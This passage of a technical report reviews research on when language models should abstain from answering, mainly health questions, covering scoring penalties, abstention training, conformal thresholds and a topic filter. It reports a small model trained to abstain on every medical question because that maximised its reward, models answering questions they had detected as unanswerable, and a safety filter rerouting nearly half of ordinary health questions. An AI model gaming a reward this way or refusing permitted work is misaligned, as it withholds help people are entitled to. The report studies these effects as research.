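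### Changing the grading

Kalai and colleagues propose penalizing errors and stating the penalty in each question, along with an instruction to answer only if the model is more than t confident. A right answer would earn 1 point, "I don't know" would earn 0, and a wrong answer would lose t/(1 − t) points. At t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points, so abstaining scores better on average when the model's confidence is below 75%. They want to add this rule to the most popular tests, because a separate test for made-up answers would have little influence on developers.

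The *Nature* version tests the idea on a simple safeguard in which a model answers twice and abstains if the answers conflict. Under ordinary grading, the safeguard lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 49% to 42%, so a developer seeking high accuracy would reject it. With a stated penalty of 1 point per error, the safeguard raised GPT-5's score from 0.18 to 0.30. Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 followed the same pattern. This shows that the new grading would favor an existing safeguard, but it does not show that models developed under that grading would guess less.

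Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that real users rarely state a threshold. Their scoring also treats all errors on a question alike, although in medicine a tenfold overdose is much worse than a slightly low dose.

Training on human preferences can encourage guessing, as grading does, because human raters often prefer confident answers, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025). *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a proof that no language model can be correct on every possible input. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that made-up answers are still avoidable because a model can abstain. Both claims can be true, since a model doesn't have to know everything to decline questions it can't answer.

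A more practical objection is that models may not respond to the stated penalty. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested 12 versions of small open models on general-knowledge questions. Adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the stakes by moving the stated threshold from 50% to 90% changed the rate by less than 1 percentage point.

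The four larger models in the *Nature* test abstained more as the threshold rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 points, all of them scored worse than a model that always abstains. These results are evidence against relying on a stated penalty to control current models. They are weaker evidence about what would happen if developers used such scores throughout training.

### Training on examples

The simplest training method uses questions that the model gets wrong. A well-known version is called R-Tuning:

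1. Ask the model many questions with known answers.
2. For each question it gets right, use the correct answer as the training target.
3. For each question it gets wrong, use "I don't know" as the target.
4. Train the model to produce these targets.

Using the correct answer as the target in step 3 would teach the model those particular facts. Using "I don't know" instead is meant to teach the model to decline other questions that it would also get wrong. The labels describe what one particular model did not know before training, so developers have to collect them again for each new model.

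### Rewarding abstention

In reinforcement learning, the model gives several responses to each question, and training makes those that score above the average more likely. Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores −1 and "I don't know" scores 0.3. If a model gives three right answers, four wrong ones and one "I don't know", the average score is about −0.09, so training makes the right answers and "I don't know" more likely. If it gives seven right answers and one "I don't know", the average is about 0.91, so training makes "I don't know" less likely for that question.

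Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, using MedMCQA, a set of Indian medical entrance exam questions, with "I don't know" added as a fifth option. They trained two small models, Granite-3.3-2B and Qwen-3-4B, with different rewards for abstaining. The table shows the percentages of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. Abstaining earns more than answering when the chance of being right is below the value in the second column.

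| Reward for abstaining | Abstaining pays below | Granite: right / wrong / abstained | Qwen: right / wrong / abstained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | – | 45 / 49 / 7 | 65 / 27 / 7 |
| −0.5 | 25% | 49 / 51 / 0 | 61 / 39 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46 / 46 / 7 | 60 / 33 / 7 |
| 0 | 50% | 15 / 6 / 78 | 56 / 27 / 16 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48 / 10 / 41 |

When the reward for abstaining was −0.5, abstaining gave a higher expected reward than answering only if the model's chance of being correct was below 25%, the chance of guessing correctly among four options. Neither model abstained. When the reward was 0.3, Granite abstained on every question. This is useless to a patient, but Granite received an average reward of 0.3, whereas answering every question would have averaged slightly less than zero because it was right less than half the time.

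Qwen's result at 0.3 is more useful. Wrong answers fell from 27.3% to 10.3%, but right answers also fell, from 65.4% to 48.0%, so about half of the additional abstentions replaced correct answers. This was still better than declining the same number of questions at random, which would have left about 41% right and 17% wrong.

The test set had only about 100 questions, so each of these percentages could easily be off by several points. The comparison also shows only net changes, since training may have changed some of Qwen's answers as well as its abstentions.

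Rewarding abstention did not work for Granite on open-ended mathematics problems. Before training, it output "I don't know" on only 0.03% of problems, so there were almost no abstentions to reward. Jha and colleagues therefore first trained Granite on examples containing "I don't know" and then used reinforcement learning.

Jha and colleagues compared two ways of choosing which training examples to label "I don't know." One followed R-Tuning and labeled the problems that Granite got wrong, and the other labeled a random 30% of the examples. Random labeling did better, with 35% right and 26% wrong, compared with 21% right and 34% wrong for R-Tuning. They attribute this to R-Tuning labeling about 60% of its examples "I don't know," which taught the model to abstain too much.

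Random labels contain no information about what a model knows. Training Granite on them raised its abstention rate on MedMCQA to 21% but cut right and wrong answers by similar proportions, much as declining at random would. So training can make a model say "I don't know" more often without making it much better at choosing when to say it.

### Noticing a gap without stopping

A model may also detect that a question is unanswerable and answer it anyway. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025; presented at the AAAI conference in 2026) tested five open reasoning models on mathematics problems with missing or contradictory information. The prompt told the models to reply "I don't know" if a problem was unsolvable. They did so on 17% to 54% of the unanswerable problems. In some failures the model invented the missing fact, and in others it kept reasoning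 until it reached the length limit.

The researchers interrupted the failed attempts and asked for an immediate answer. In more than half of the attempts that had run out of space, the model correctly answered "I don't know" at one of these interruptions. The researchers also asked the models to explain why each problem was unanswerable, and many of the explanations were correct. But this request told the models that the problem was flawed, so the correct explanations are weak evidence that they had already noticed.

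Probes on the models' activations provide better evidence. By the end of the reasoning, most of the probes separated answerable from unanswerable problems with more than 80% accuracy, so the activations contained information about the flaw even when it did not determine the answer. Liu and colleagues used this signal to steer the models toward abstaining as they reasoned. The weakest model's abstention rate rose from 17% to 61%, while its accuracy on answerable problems fell by only 1 percentage point.

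*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar gap between models' stated confidence and their decisions. The prompts set the penalty for an error at up to 100 times the reward for a right answer, yet the models almost never abstained. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, all ten models scored worse at high penalties than if they had always abstained.

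Scores improved when software applied the right threshold to each model's stated confidence, because the models had not been acting on the doubt they expressed. GPT-5-mini's score rose from −0.54 to −0.09, on a scale where always abstaining scores 0. But every model's score stayed below zero because the models' stated confidence was often far too high.

### Judging before solving

Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, trained models to decide whether a question is answerable before trying to solve it. In their method, called Judge-Then-Solve, the model:

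1. lists what the question provides and what it asks for;
2. checks whether anything necessary is missing;
3. writes "ANSWERABLE" or "UNANSWERABLE";
4. solves the problem in the first case, or stops and explains what is missing in the second.

The researchers first trained the models on 1,091 examples in this format. They then used reinforcement learning to reward responses that followed the format, acted on the written verdict, and either answered correctly or abstained when information was missing. They deducted a point for abstaining on an answerable question.

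They compared the trained models with the original models, both without a special prompt and with one telling them to check for missing information first. The last column of the table is an estimate, calculated by multiplying the share of answerable questions each model answered by its published correctness rate.

| Model and method | Noticed missing information | Abstained | Answerable questions answered correctly |
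| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B, original | 45% | 19% | 92% |
| With prompt | 57% | 53% | 89% |
| With Judge-Then-Solve | 89% | 89% | 80% |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking, original | 53% | 21% | 98% |
| With prompt | 73% | 66% | 93% |
| With Judge-Then-Solve | 73% | 72% | 88% |

The original models detected missing information about half the time but abstained on only about a fifth of the questions. Judge-Then-Solve almost eliminated this gap between detection and abstention. For DeepSeek, it also greatly improved detection. For Qwen, the prompt alone matched Judge-Then-Solve's detection rate and achieved most of its gain in abstention, with fewer unnecessary abstentions.

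Gu and colleagues report that correctness on answerable questions fell by 4 to 5 percentage points, which they describe as mild. But their correctness rates appear to exclude abstentions, since one intermediate version was 89% correct while answering only 77% of the questions. With abstentions included, correctness fell by an estimated 12 points for DeepSeek and 9 for Qwen. A developer should therefore try the prompt before paying for the training.

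The test questions included MedIQ, a set of medical diagnosis cases, some of which lack necessary information. The published averages combine MedIQ with questions on mathematics, history and science, so they don't show how well the method works on medical cases. The method may suit questions like the earlier one about ibuprofen, where the missing information is about the patient. But the model would be stopping too early if the known facts are already enough to answer the question or the symptoms call for urgent care.

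### Controlling abstention without training for it

Models trained to abstain often score better than models that use only a threshold. A trained model can reduce its error rate by answering more questions correctly or by choosing better which answers to withhold. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares methods at the same coverage to separate these effects.

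TruthRL is a reinforcement learning method that gives a model a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error. The original model would have been wrong on 84.3% of the questions where the trained model abstained. Abstaining based on a threshold for the original model's semantic entropy worked about as well, with a corresponding figure of 84.6%. The trained model made fewer errors overall because the training had also improved its answers.

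Zhang and colleagues therefore tried a simpler approach. They trained the model only to answer correctly, with no reward for abstaining, and withheld answers whose confidence signal fell below a threshold. Their best version used a probe on the model's activations. The table shows average error rates among answered questions for three models on three sets of general-knowledge questions. Each row compares the methods at the same coverage.

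| Abstention training method | Its error rate | Threshold on the original model | Accuracy training, then a threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 24.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL | 26.9% | 31.5% | 26.0% |
| UCPO, a newer reinforcement learning method | 32.0% | 26.1% | 22.6% |

The new approach has only a small lead over TruthRL, with a lower error rate in 17 of 27 comparisons across three versions of TruthRL. Its clearer advantage is that a clinic could adjust how often the model declines to answer without retraining it, using a strict threshold for drug doses and a looser one for general advice. By contrast, changing TruthRL's reward for abstaining from −0.5 to 0.5 moved its coverage by less than 5 percentage points in eight of nine settings.

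In Jha and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, a smaller change in the reward moved Granite from never abstaining to always abstaining. The two experiments used different models, questions and training, so it is hard to say why their results differed. In both cases, a developer could not rely on the reward to set the abstention rate.

A weakness of separating the two steps is that accuracy training often made the models' own confidence signals less informative, especially for Llama-3.1-8B. The probe degraded less because the researchers refitted it after training, which requires newly labeled answers.

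Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, also got better results by leaving the answering model unchanged. They trained a separate copy of Qwen3-14B to judge whether the original model's answers were right. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, this selector achieved 30.9% coverage with a 14.5% error rate, compared with 20.2% and 23.0% for a calibrated threshold on the original model's own judgment. Training the answering model with reinforcement learning brought no consistent gain, but each run used only 504 questions, while the selector was trained on answers to 2,000.

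Developers who cannot train the model can change the prompt instead. *I-CALM* (2026) states the rewards for answering and abstaining in the prompt, asks for the model's confidence, and encourages truthfulness. Moon's results are a reason to test whether the model responds to the stated rewards or only to the invitation to abstain.

### Recognizing ignorance or a familiar kind of question

A model should abstain appropriately on new topics and under new instructions if it has learned to detect gaps in its knowledge. If it had learned only what unanswerable questions look like, it would do well mainly on questions similar to its training examples.

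There is some evidence that models use more than a question's appearance when deciding whether to abstain. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) tested whether abstentions depended on a model's confidence or on other features, such as the question's difficulty and topic, and concluded that confidence drives them. But it studied a tendency that models already had, not one they learned from abstention training.

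The evidence on whether training carries over to new material is mixed. Terven and colleagues trained their selector only on TriviaQA, then tested it on a second set of general-knowledge questions called NQ-Open. It did better than the calibrated threshold but scored below a system that always abstains, because its errors lowered the score more than its right answers raised it. This happened even though both sets contain short factual questions. Moving from exam questions to patients' messages would be a much larger change.

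Moon trained OLMo 3 7B, an open model, to answer or abstain according to a confidence threshold stated in the prompt. The training used two thresholds, and the model did not respond consistently to others. Adding one line to the prompt also made it stop abstaining. A model that compared its own chance of being right with the stated threshold should have handled both the new thresholds and the added line. A version trained on four thresholds answered fewer questions as the threshold rose, but it still often departed from the rule it had learned.

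Gu and colleagues' results are more encouraging. They trained their models mostly on mathematics problems, and average abstention also improved on a test that included history, science and medicine. They pooled the subjects, so the size of the gain in each is unclear. Still, the skill of checking whether a question contains everything needed to answer it could plausibly apply across subjects.

That skill would not help when the model lacks a fact or has learned an outdated one, because the question can still look complete. A model that learned the old mammogram guideline could correctly judge that a question about the starting age is answerable and still reply "50".

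## Choosing the point at which the system stops answering

Whichever confidence signal a developer uses, they have to decide how confident the system must be to answer. No single threshold suits every health question, because the harm from a wrong answer and the harm from no answer both vary. A developer can calculate the threshold from these two harms, or set a maximum error rate and search for a threshold that meets it.

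### Setting the threshold from costs

The cost-based method comes from C. K. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), which dealt with pattern recognition systems. Suppose a right answer costs 0, a wrong answer costs W and abstaining costs A. If an answer has probability p of being right, giving it costs (1 − p) × W on average. That is less than A when

p > 1 − A/W

Only the ratio of the two costs matters, and it is the α in Kompa and colleagues' version of the rule.

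Suppose a parent asks a chatbot how much of a painkiller to give a small child. A wrong dose could be dangerous, and a pharmacist can check the dose quickly, so the developer sets A = 1 and W = 20. If another user asks how to sleep better, bad advice would do less damage, so the developer sets W = 4. The table compares the two cases when the chatbot has an 85% chance of being right.

| | Child's dose | Sleep advice |
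| --- | --- | --- |
| Threshold, 1 − A/W | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| Average cost of answering | 0.15 × 20 = 3 | 0.15 × 4 = 0.6 |
| Cost of abstaining | 1 | 1 |
| Cheaper choice | Abstain | Answer |

One system can use both thresholds if it can tell the two kinds of question apart. The version of Chow's rule in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) allows a different cost of abstaining for each case.

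The ratio also sets how many unnecessary abstentions the developer will accept. Withholding 19 right answers to prevent one error breaks even at W = 20, as does withholding three at W = 4. In Bentegeac and colleagues' test, GPT-4o would have declined about 28 of every 100 questions at the best threshold on its token probabilities, including nine it would have got wrong. If each abstention counts as 1 and each error as 4, the abstentions total 28 and the errors they prevent total 36, so abstaining is worthwhile even though about two thirds of the abstentions are unnecessary.

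### When the confidence is wrong

Chow's rule needs the true probability that an answer is right, but a system has only an estimate. Small errors in the estimate are often harmless. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that with a threshold of 80%, it makes no difference whether the probability is 88% or 96%. An error changes the system's decision only when the estimate and the true probability fall on opposite sides of the threshold.

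In Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho's test, GPT-6 Sol was right only 41% of the time when it stated a confidence between 80% and 90%. A system with a 75% threshold would give all of these answers. At W = 4, each would incur an average penalty of 0.59 × 4 = 2.36, more than twice the penalty for abstaining. An underconfident model instead withholds answers that it should give.

*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the probabilities contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class of answer. Developers can also correct the probabilities by measuring how often the model is right at each confidence level on questions with known answers, then replacing the model's confidence with the measured rate.

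Moon tried this on 12 versions of small open models, using P(True), the probability a model assigns to its own answer being true. The table shows the average results on 500 general-knowledge questions.

| Threshold | Questions answered | Accuracy of those answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 46% | 71% |
| 75% | 17% | 82% |
| 90% | 4% | 89% |

Coverage fell sharply as the threshold rose, as it should. This did not happen when Moon only stated the threshold in the prompt. At a 90% threshold, however, the system answered almost no questions and did barely better than if it had always abstained.

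The correction needed only a few hundred labeled questions. Moon tested one model, OLMo 3 7B, using Kalai and colleagues' scoring at a 75% threshold, where an error loses 3 points and always abstaining scores 0. The uncorrected signal averaged −0.89 per question. Correcting it with 100 labeled questions raised the average to −0.04, 200 raised it to +0.02, and 2,540 raised it only to +0.04.

The result also depended on where the labeled questions came from. When Moon corrected the signal on TriviaQA and used it on PopQA, another set of short factual questions, the models at the 75% threshold did worse than if they had always abstained. When Moon corrected the signal on PopQA and used it on TriviaQA, the correction was too cautious. A developer who calibrates a system on exam questions and then deploys it on patients' messages risks doing worse than if the system always abstained.

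### Reading the curve of risk against coverage

It is difficult to put a number on the harm of a wrong answer, and people may disagree about it. A developer can instead calculate selective risk (the error rate among answered questions) and coverage at every possible threshold, then plot one against the other. The table lists these values for the ten questions from the start of the report. The last two columns add up the penalties, with A = 1.

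| Lowest confidence answered | Coverage | Wrong answers | Selective risk | Total cost, W = 4 | Total cost, W = 20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | 10% | 0 | 0% | 9 | 9 |
| 92% | 20% | 0 | 0% | 8 | 8 |
| 88% | 30% | 1 | 33% | 11 | 27 |
| 85% | 40% | 1 | 25% | 10 | 26 |
| 80% | 50% | 1 | 20% | 9 | 25 |
| 75% | 60% | 1 | 17% | 8 | 24 |
| 60% | 70% | 2 | 29% | 11 | 43 |
| 50% | 80% | 2 | 25% | 10 | 42 |
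| 40% | 90% | 3 | 33% | 13 | 61 |
| 30% | 100% | 4 | 40% | 16 | 80 |

The right-hand end of the curve, at 100% coverage, shows the error rate when the system answers every question. Further left, the system abstains more often. If the signal were useless, the curve would be flat at about 40%, because abstaining would remove right and wrong answers in equal proportion. A perfect signal would keep the risk at zero up to 60% coverage, since six of the ten answers are right.

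This curve is jagged because the system answered question 3 wrongly with 88% confidence. That error has the largest effect at low coverage, where the system answers few questions, so the left end of any such curve is unreliable unless the test is big. The best threshold also depends heavily on W. At W = 4, answering two questions is as good as answering six. At W = 20, any threshold at which the system answers question 3 gives a higher total penalty than abstaining on all ten questions, which would give a penalty of 10.

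Researchers often summarize the curve by the area under it, and a smaller area is better. Averaging the ten risks in the table gives about 22%, compared with 40% for a useless signal. But the area depends on the model's accuracy as well as on the signal, so a more accurate model can have a smaller area even if its confidence is uninformative. In *Unanimously Wrong*, a signal close to chance had an area of 0.22 with one model on MedQA and 0.19 with a more accurate one. A clinic that plans to answer 80% of questions learns more from comparing systems at 80% coverage than from comparing their areas. The test questions also have to be representative of those the system will receive, as the survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) notes.

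A developer can easily choose a threshold that hits a target coverage. In *Knowing When to Quit* (2026), researchers repeatedly chose a threshold on half of a test set and applied it to the other half, and the abstention rate was within 1.2 percentage points of the target on average. A target error rate is harder to hit, because errors are rarer than abstentions and the developer can count them only where the right answer is known.

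### Conformal abstention

A developer can pick the loosest threshold that meets the target on the calibration set, but if they try many thresholds, the one they pick may have met it by luck. Statistical methods add a safety margin and, under certain assumptions, guarantee that the chosen threshold meets the target.

Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024) developed one of these in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*. Google's Gemini Pro answered each question once and then ten more times with added randomness. The confidence signal was the number of extra answers that matched the first, as judged by Gemini itself. If the system would give k wrong answers on n calibration questions, their formula for an acceptable threshold simplifies to

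(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ target

The extra 1 in the numerator counts the next, unseen question as an error. With 399 calibration questions and a target of 10%, the system may make at most 39 errors, because (39 + 1)/(399 + 1) is exactly 10%. The developer uses the lowest threshold that stays within this limit.

The researchers tested the method on trivia questions and on puzzles about when a person could have visited a place. On the puzzles, with a 10% target and 3,200 calibration questions, the system using a version of the matching signal answered 8.2% of new questions wrongly and abstained on 11.7%. With a threshold on the answer's token probabilities instead, it had to abstain on about 23% to reach the same error rate. The safety margin had almost no effect with so many calibration questions, so the difference came from the signal.

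The guarantee limits wrong answers as a share of all questions, including those the system declines. If the system answers only 200 of the 399 questions and gets 39 wrong, it meets the 10% target, even though 19.5% of its answers are wrong. Selective risk, the share of given answers that are wrong, is more useful because patients see only the answers.

The researchers counted errors this way because the method requires a quantity that never rises as the threshold becomes stricter. The number of wrong answers meets this condition, but selective risk can rise. In the ten-question table, it rises from 17% to 33% when a stricter threshold cuts coverage from 60% to 30%. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) likewise distinguishes this family of methods from those that control the error rate among accepted answers.

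The basic version also guarantees the error rate only on average over many possible calibration sets. A developer has only one set, which may be unrepresentative. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues therefore also tested versions whose guarantee is designed to hold with 95% probability over the choice of set.

### Learn-then-Test

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021) proposed a method in *Learn then Test* that can control selective risk directly. It treats each threshold as a hypothesis to be tested:

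1. List some candidate thresholds before looking at the calibration results.
2. For each candidate, assume that the true selective risk is above the target.
3. Calculate how likely the calibration results would be if the risk were exactly at the target. A very small probability is evidence that the assumption is false.
4. Approve the candidates whose probability is small enough, allowing for the number of candidates tested.
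5. Use whichever approved threshold has the highest coverage.

Suppose the target is 10%, and at one candidate threshold the system answers 200 calibration questions and gets 10 wrong. The observed error rate is 5%, but it could be low by luck. If the true rate were 10%, the expected number of errors would be 20, and the probability of seeing 10 or fewer would be

P(X ≤ 10) = Σ C(200, k) × 0.1^k × 0.9^(200 − k), summed from k = 0 to 10, ≈ 0.008

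C(200, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the 200 answers are wrong. This sum is called the exact binomial tail.

Say the developer is testing five candidates and accepts a 5% chance of approving at least one bad threshold. The simplest adjustment, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% equally among them, so the limit for each candidate is 0.05 / 5 = 0.01. Since 0.008 is below 0.01, this threshold passes.

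It passes narrowly, as other possible results show.

| Questions answered | Wrong answers | Observed error rate | Binomial tail | Passes at 0.01? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 200 | 10 | 5% | 0.008 | Yes |
| 200 | 11 | 5.5% | 0.017 | No |
| 100 | 5 | 5% | 0.058 | No |
| 44 | 0 | 0% | 0.0097 | Yes |

Testing more candidates also makes approval harder. With 20 candidates, the significance level falls to 0.0025, and the system could make at most eight errors in 200 answers. Stricter targets need far more data. To show at the 0.01 level that its error rate is below 1%, a system would have to answer 459 questions without a mistake.

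Angelopoulos and colleagues describe an alternative to Bonferroni that tests the thresholds in a fixed order, usually from strictest to loosest, and stops at the first failure. Each test can then use the full 5%. A looser threshold often passes this way, but one confident error near the start can end the testing before any threshold passes. *Unanimously Wrong* used Bonferroni because of this risk.

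That paper applied Learn-then-Test to medical exam questions that a small open model, Qwen3-8B, had answered eight times each. The researchers calibrated questions with unanimous first answers separately from contested ones. With 20 candidates per group, they tested each candidate at a level of 0.05 / 40 = 0.00125. They ran the method on 50 random splits of the data. With a target error rate of 15%, it approved answering 55% of the unanimous MedQA questions on average, and 9.0% of the answers to new questions were wrong. The error rate did not exceed the target in any split.

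Much of the abstention occurred because the calibration set was too small to show that the system could answer more questions and still meet the 15% error target. The unanimous answers were wrong only 13.4% of the time, so answering all of them would have met the target. With a larger set, approved coverage rose to 89%, and the researchers could certify a 10% target for the first time, at 22% coverage.

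The guarantee holds even if the confidence signal is uncalibrated or poor. A poor signal ranks wrong answers among the right ones, so fewer thresholds pass and the system answers fewer questions, possibly none.

### What the guarantee leaves out

A system with a guaranteed selective risk of 10% can still give a particular patient an answer that is almost certainly wrong. The guarantee applies to an average, which is how *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) defines risk. Suppose a system has a 2% chance of error on each of 90 answers and a 32% chance on each of ten others. Its average error rate is 5%, but at W = 20 Chow's rule would withhold those ten. When errors are dangerous, a target for the average can't replace a threshold for individual answers.

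Errors on rare diseases can also go unnoticed in the average. If one question in 200 concerns a certain disease, the system could get every question about it wrong and add only half a percentage point to its error rate. Larger groups can miss the target too. In *Unanimously Wrong*, the error rate for emergency medicine was 19.1%, above the target of 15%, though the sample was small.

The guarantee also assumes that new questions come from the same source as the calibration set. *Unanimously Wrong* advises hospitals to calibrate on their own cases and recalibrate when the mix of cases changes. New medical guidelines are another problem because they change the right answers to the same questions. If the answer key still gives 50 as the age to start mammograms, calibration will count the outdated answer as correct and may certify a system that repeats it.

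The binomial calculation treats all errors alike. Learn-then-Test can weight errors by severity using a different formula, so a developer could score a minor slip as 0.1 and a dangerous dose as 1. Omissions, the main source of severe errors in the NOHARM benchmark, count only if the people or models grading the calibration answers mark them as errors.

### A filter that responds to topics

A system can also withhold answers for reasons unrelated to what it knows. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with a safeguard that rerouted requests to another model, Claude Opus 4.8, when they seemed to involve cybersecurity, biology or chemistry. Anthropic said this rerouting affected fewer than 5% of sessions.

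In *Safety-Filter Fallback on Consumer Health Questions During the Initial Claude Fable 5 Deployment*, Adiniaev, Omar and colleagues (2026) measured how often ordinary health questions were rerouted by the safety filter. They took the first 500 questions in alphabetical order from HealthSearchQA, a collection of 3,173 health searches. Between June 9 and 12, they entered each question once, in a new chat with default settings. Two reviewers recorded whether a rerouting notice appeared before the answer.

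The safeguard rerouted 243 of the questions (48.6%). Fable 5 began answering the other 257, but a safety interruption cut off 21 of those answers, leaving 236 questions (47.2%) that it answered completely. The table shows how the rerouting rate varied by subject and question type.

| Questions | Rerouted |
| --- | --- |
| Cancer | 32 of 36 (89%) |
| Reproduction and pregnancy | 23 of 29 (79%) |
| Infectious disease | 34 of 50 (68%) |
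| Mental and behavioral health | 5 of 19 (26%) |
| Prognosis or severity | 101 of 160 (63%) |
| Definitions | 137 of 276 (50%) |
| Diagnosis or treatment | 1 of 55 (2%) |

The safeguard rerouted half of the definition questions and none of the 21 treatment questions. Missing knowledge does not easily explain this pattern, because definitions are probably among the easier health questions for a model, while the right treatment often depends on details about the patient. Vocabulary is a more likely explanation. The safeguard rerouted 27 of the 30 questions containing "cancer" and 21 of the 22 containing "survive". It rerouted "Can you survive ovarian cancer?" but not "Does a lump mean cancer?" The researchers did not test reworded versions of the same question, so they could not separate the effect of wording from that of subject.

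*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* calls this kind of design a separated rejector, which is a filter that screens each input without any information from the model that would answer it. Such a filter can't detect when that model is likely to be wrong. Abstaining for lack of knowledge requires evidence about the answer, the retrieved text or the missing details. An evaluation that counts both the filter's rejections and these abstentions as "refusals" could credit a model with detecting a gap in its knowledge when the filter had only reacted to a word.

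A topic filter still requires choosing a threshold. Anthropic later said it had deliberately set the classifiers to catch some requests that were probably harmless, with a larger margin than in any earlier launch. In Chow's framework, a company that treats helping someone make a biological weapon as an extremely serious error will accept many false alarms. Many of those false alarms affect people asking about cancer and infections.

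How much they lost is unclear, because Adiniaev and colleagues did not record whether Opus 4.8 answered the rerouted questions. Rerouting would be harmless if the second model answered well, so the 48.6% is not a rate of unnecessary abstention. The 21 interrupted answers are more worrying, because a reader may get the start of the advice without the warning that follows. The 5% figure is not directly comparable, because it covers sessions of every kind. The results also describe only the June release, before Anthropic suspended access on June 12 and brought the model back on July 1 with an additional classifier.

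The researchers put the same questions to Gemini 2.5 Flash, which declined 95 of them (19%). Only 25 of those were among the 243 that Fable 5's safeguard had rerouted. If both systems had been responding to the difficulty of the questions, the two sets would probably have overlapped more.

### What unnecessary abstention costs

Zhang and Fu (2026) warn that a system that defers too readily could withhold well-supported recommendations and delay care. Their commentary, *Ensuring trustworthy AI assisted guideline development for clinical practice*, discusses Quicker, a system that drafts recommendations for clinical guidelines. Quicker's developers had already reported that it sometimes rated evidence as weaker than it was. Zhang and Fu want thresholds to be explicit, adjustable and based on clinical consequences, and they want evaluators to count valid recommendations withheld as well as poorly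 supported ones issued. They did not test these proposals.

They also separate the strength of the medical evidence from the model's confidence that it has read the evidence correctly. A model can be confident, and correct, that the evidence for a treatment is weak. In that case, it should report that the evidence is weak instead of abstaining. Only low confidence in its own reading should trigger a referral.

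Delay enters Chow's rule through A, the harm done by abstaining. For the child's painkiller, A was set to 1 on the assumption that a pharmacist could answer quickly. If the parent would have to wait until the next day with a child in pain, declining to answer does more harm, and the developer might set A = 5. A wrong dose is as dangerous as before, so W stays at 20 and the threshold falls from 95% to 75%. Before lowering the threshold for this reason, a developer should first ask whether faster help is possible.

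Each abstention can also do more harm as abstentions accumulate, because patients wait longer for a clinician. Suppose a service receives 1,000 questions a day and answers 60% of them, leaving 400 for clinicians who can handle 300. The backlog grows by 100 a day, so after ten days 1,000 questions are waiting and a new one will wait more than three days. Urgent questions wait just as long unless someone sorts the queue by urgency.

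A service in this position can use its staffing to set a minimum coverage, here 70%, and then find the lowest selective risk that meets it. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) analyzes this version of the problem alongside Chow's. If the lowest achievable risk is still too high for the questions involved, no threshold will be safe enough, and the service needs a better model, more clinicians or a narrower range of questions.

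## What the system does instead of answering

A system that abstains still has to tell the user something. Suppose someone asks "Can I take ibuprofen for my back pain?" and the system's confidence is below its threshold. It could ask whether the person takes blood thinners or has kidney disease, give a partial answer about who should avoid ibuprofen and what else might help, or refer the person to a pharmacist. If the person also has numbness around the groin or trouble urinating, it should send them to an emergency department, because these can be signs of pressure on the spinal nerves that needs urgent surgery. All of these responses count as abstentions, but the harm from choosing the wrong one could range from a bad night's sleep to losing the use of both legs.

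### Matching the action to the gap

The right action depends on what is missing. Its urgency depends on what could happen to the person in the meantime.

| Gap | What to try first | If that fails | When to hurry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A fact the model never learned | Search a trusted source | Say which fact is missing and refer to someone who can look it up | The person is about to take the drug, or already has |
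| Advice that has changed | Search current guidelines | Give the date of the advice and refer | The old advice could cause harm soon |
| A detail about the patient | Ask for it | Give the answer for each possibility, or refer | One of the possibilities is an emergency |
| A question medicine has not settled | Say that experts are unsure and explain the options | Suggest discussing it at an appointment | Symptoms need attention whatever the evidence says |

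Asking for a missing detail works only if the person can supply it. *Medical Knowledge Is Not All You Need* (2026) tested seven models on questions from patients caring for themselves, for example while changing a wound dressing. Adding medical and procedural context reduced errors in all seven models but did not eliminate them. In one case, the patient was trying to identify a packet of Vaseline, but the assistant worked by voice and could not see it. An assistant in this position could ask what is printed on the packet.

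A partial answer needs more than a standard warning. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) scores how well a response expresses uncertainty, from 1 to 5. A generic "please consult a doctor" scores 2. Naming the source of the uncertainty, such as a missing chest X-ray, scores 3. A score of 5 requires separating what is established from what is probable, possible or unresolved, and suggesting a proportionate next step where one is relevant. For the back pain question, that might mean saying that ibuprofen helps many people but can cause serious bleeding in someone on blood thinners, and that a pharmacist can check the person's medicines.

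### Asking for the missing detail

*MediQ* (Li, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) turned medical exam cases into conversations to test whether models could ask for the information they needed. One program played the patient and had the full record. Another, the "Expert", started with only the patient's age, sex and main complaint. At each turn, the Expert could ask the patient a question or choose an answer to the exam question.

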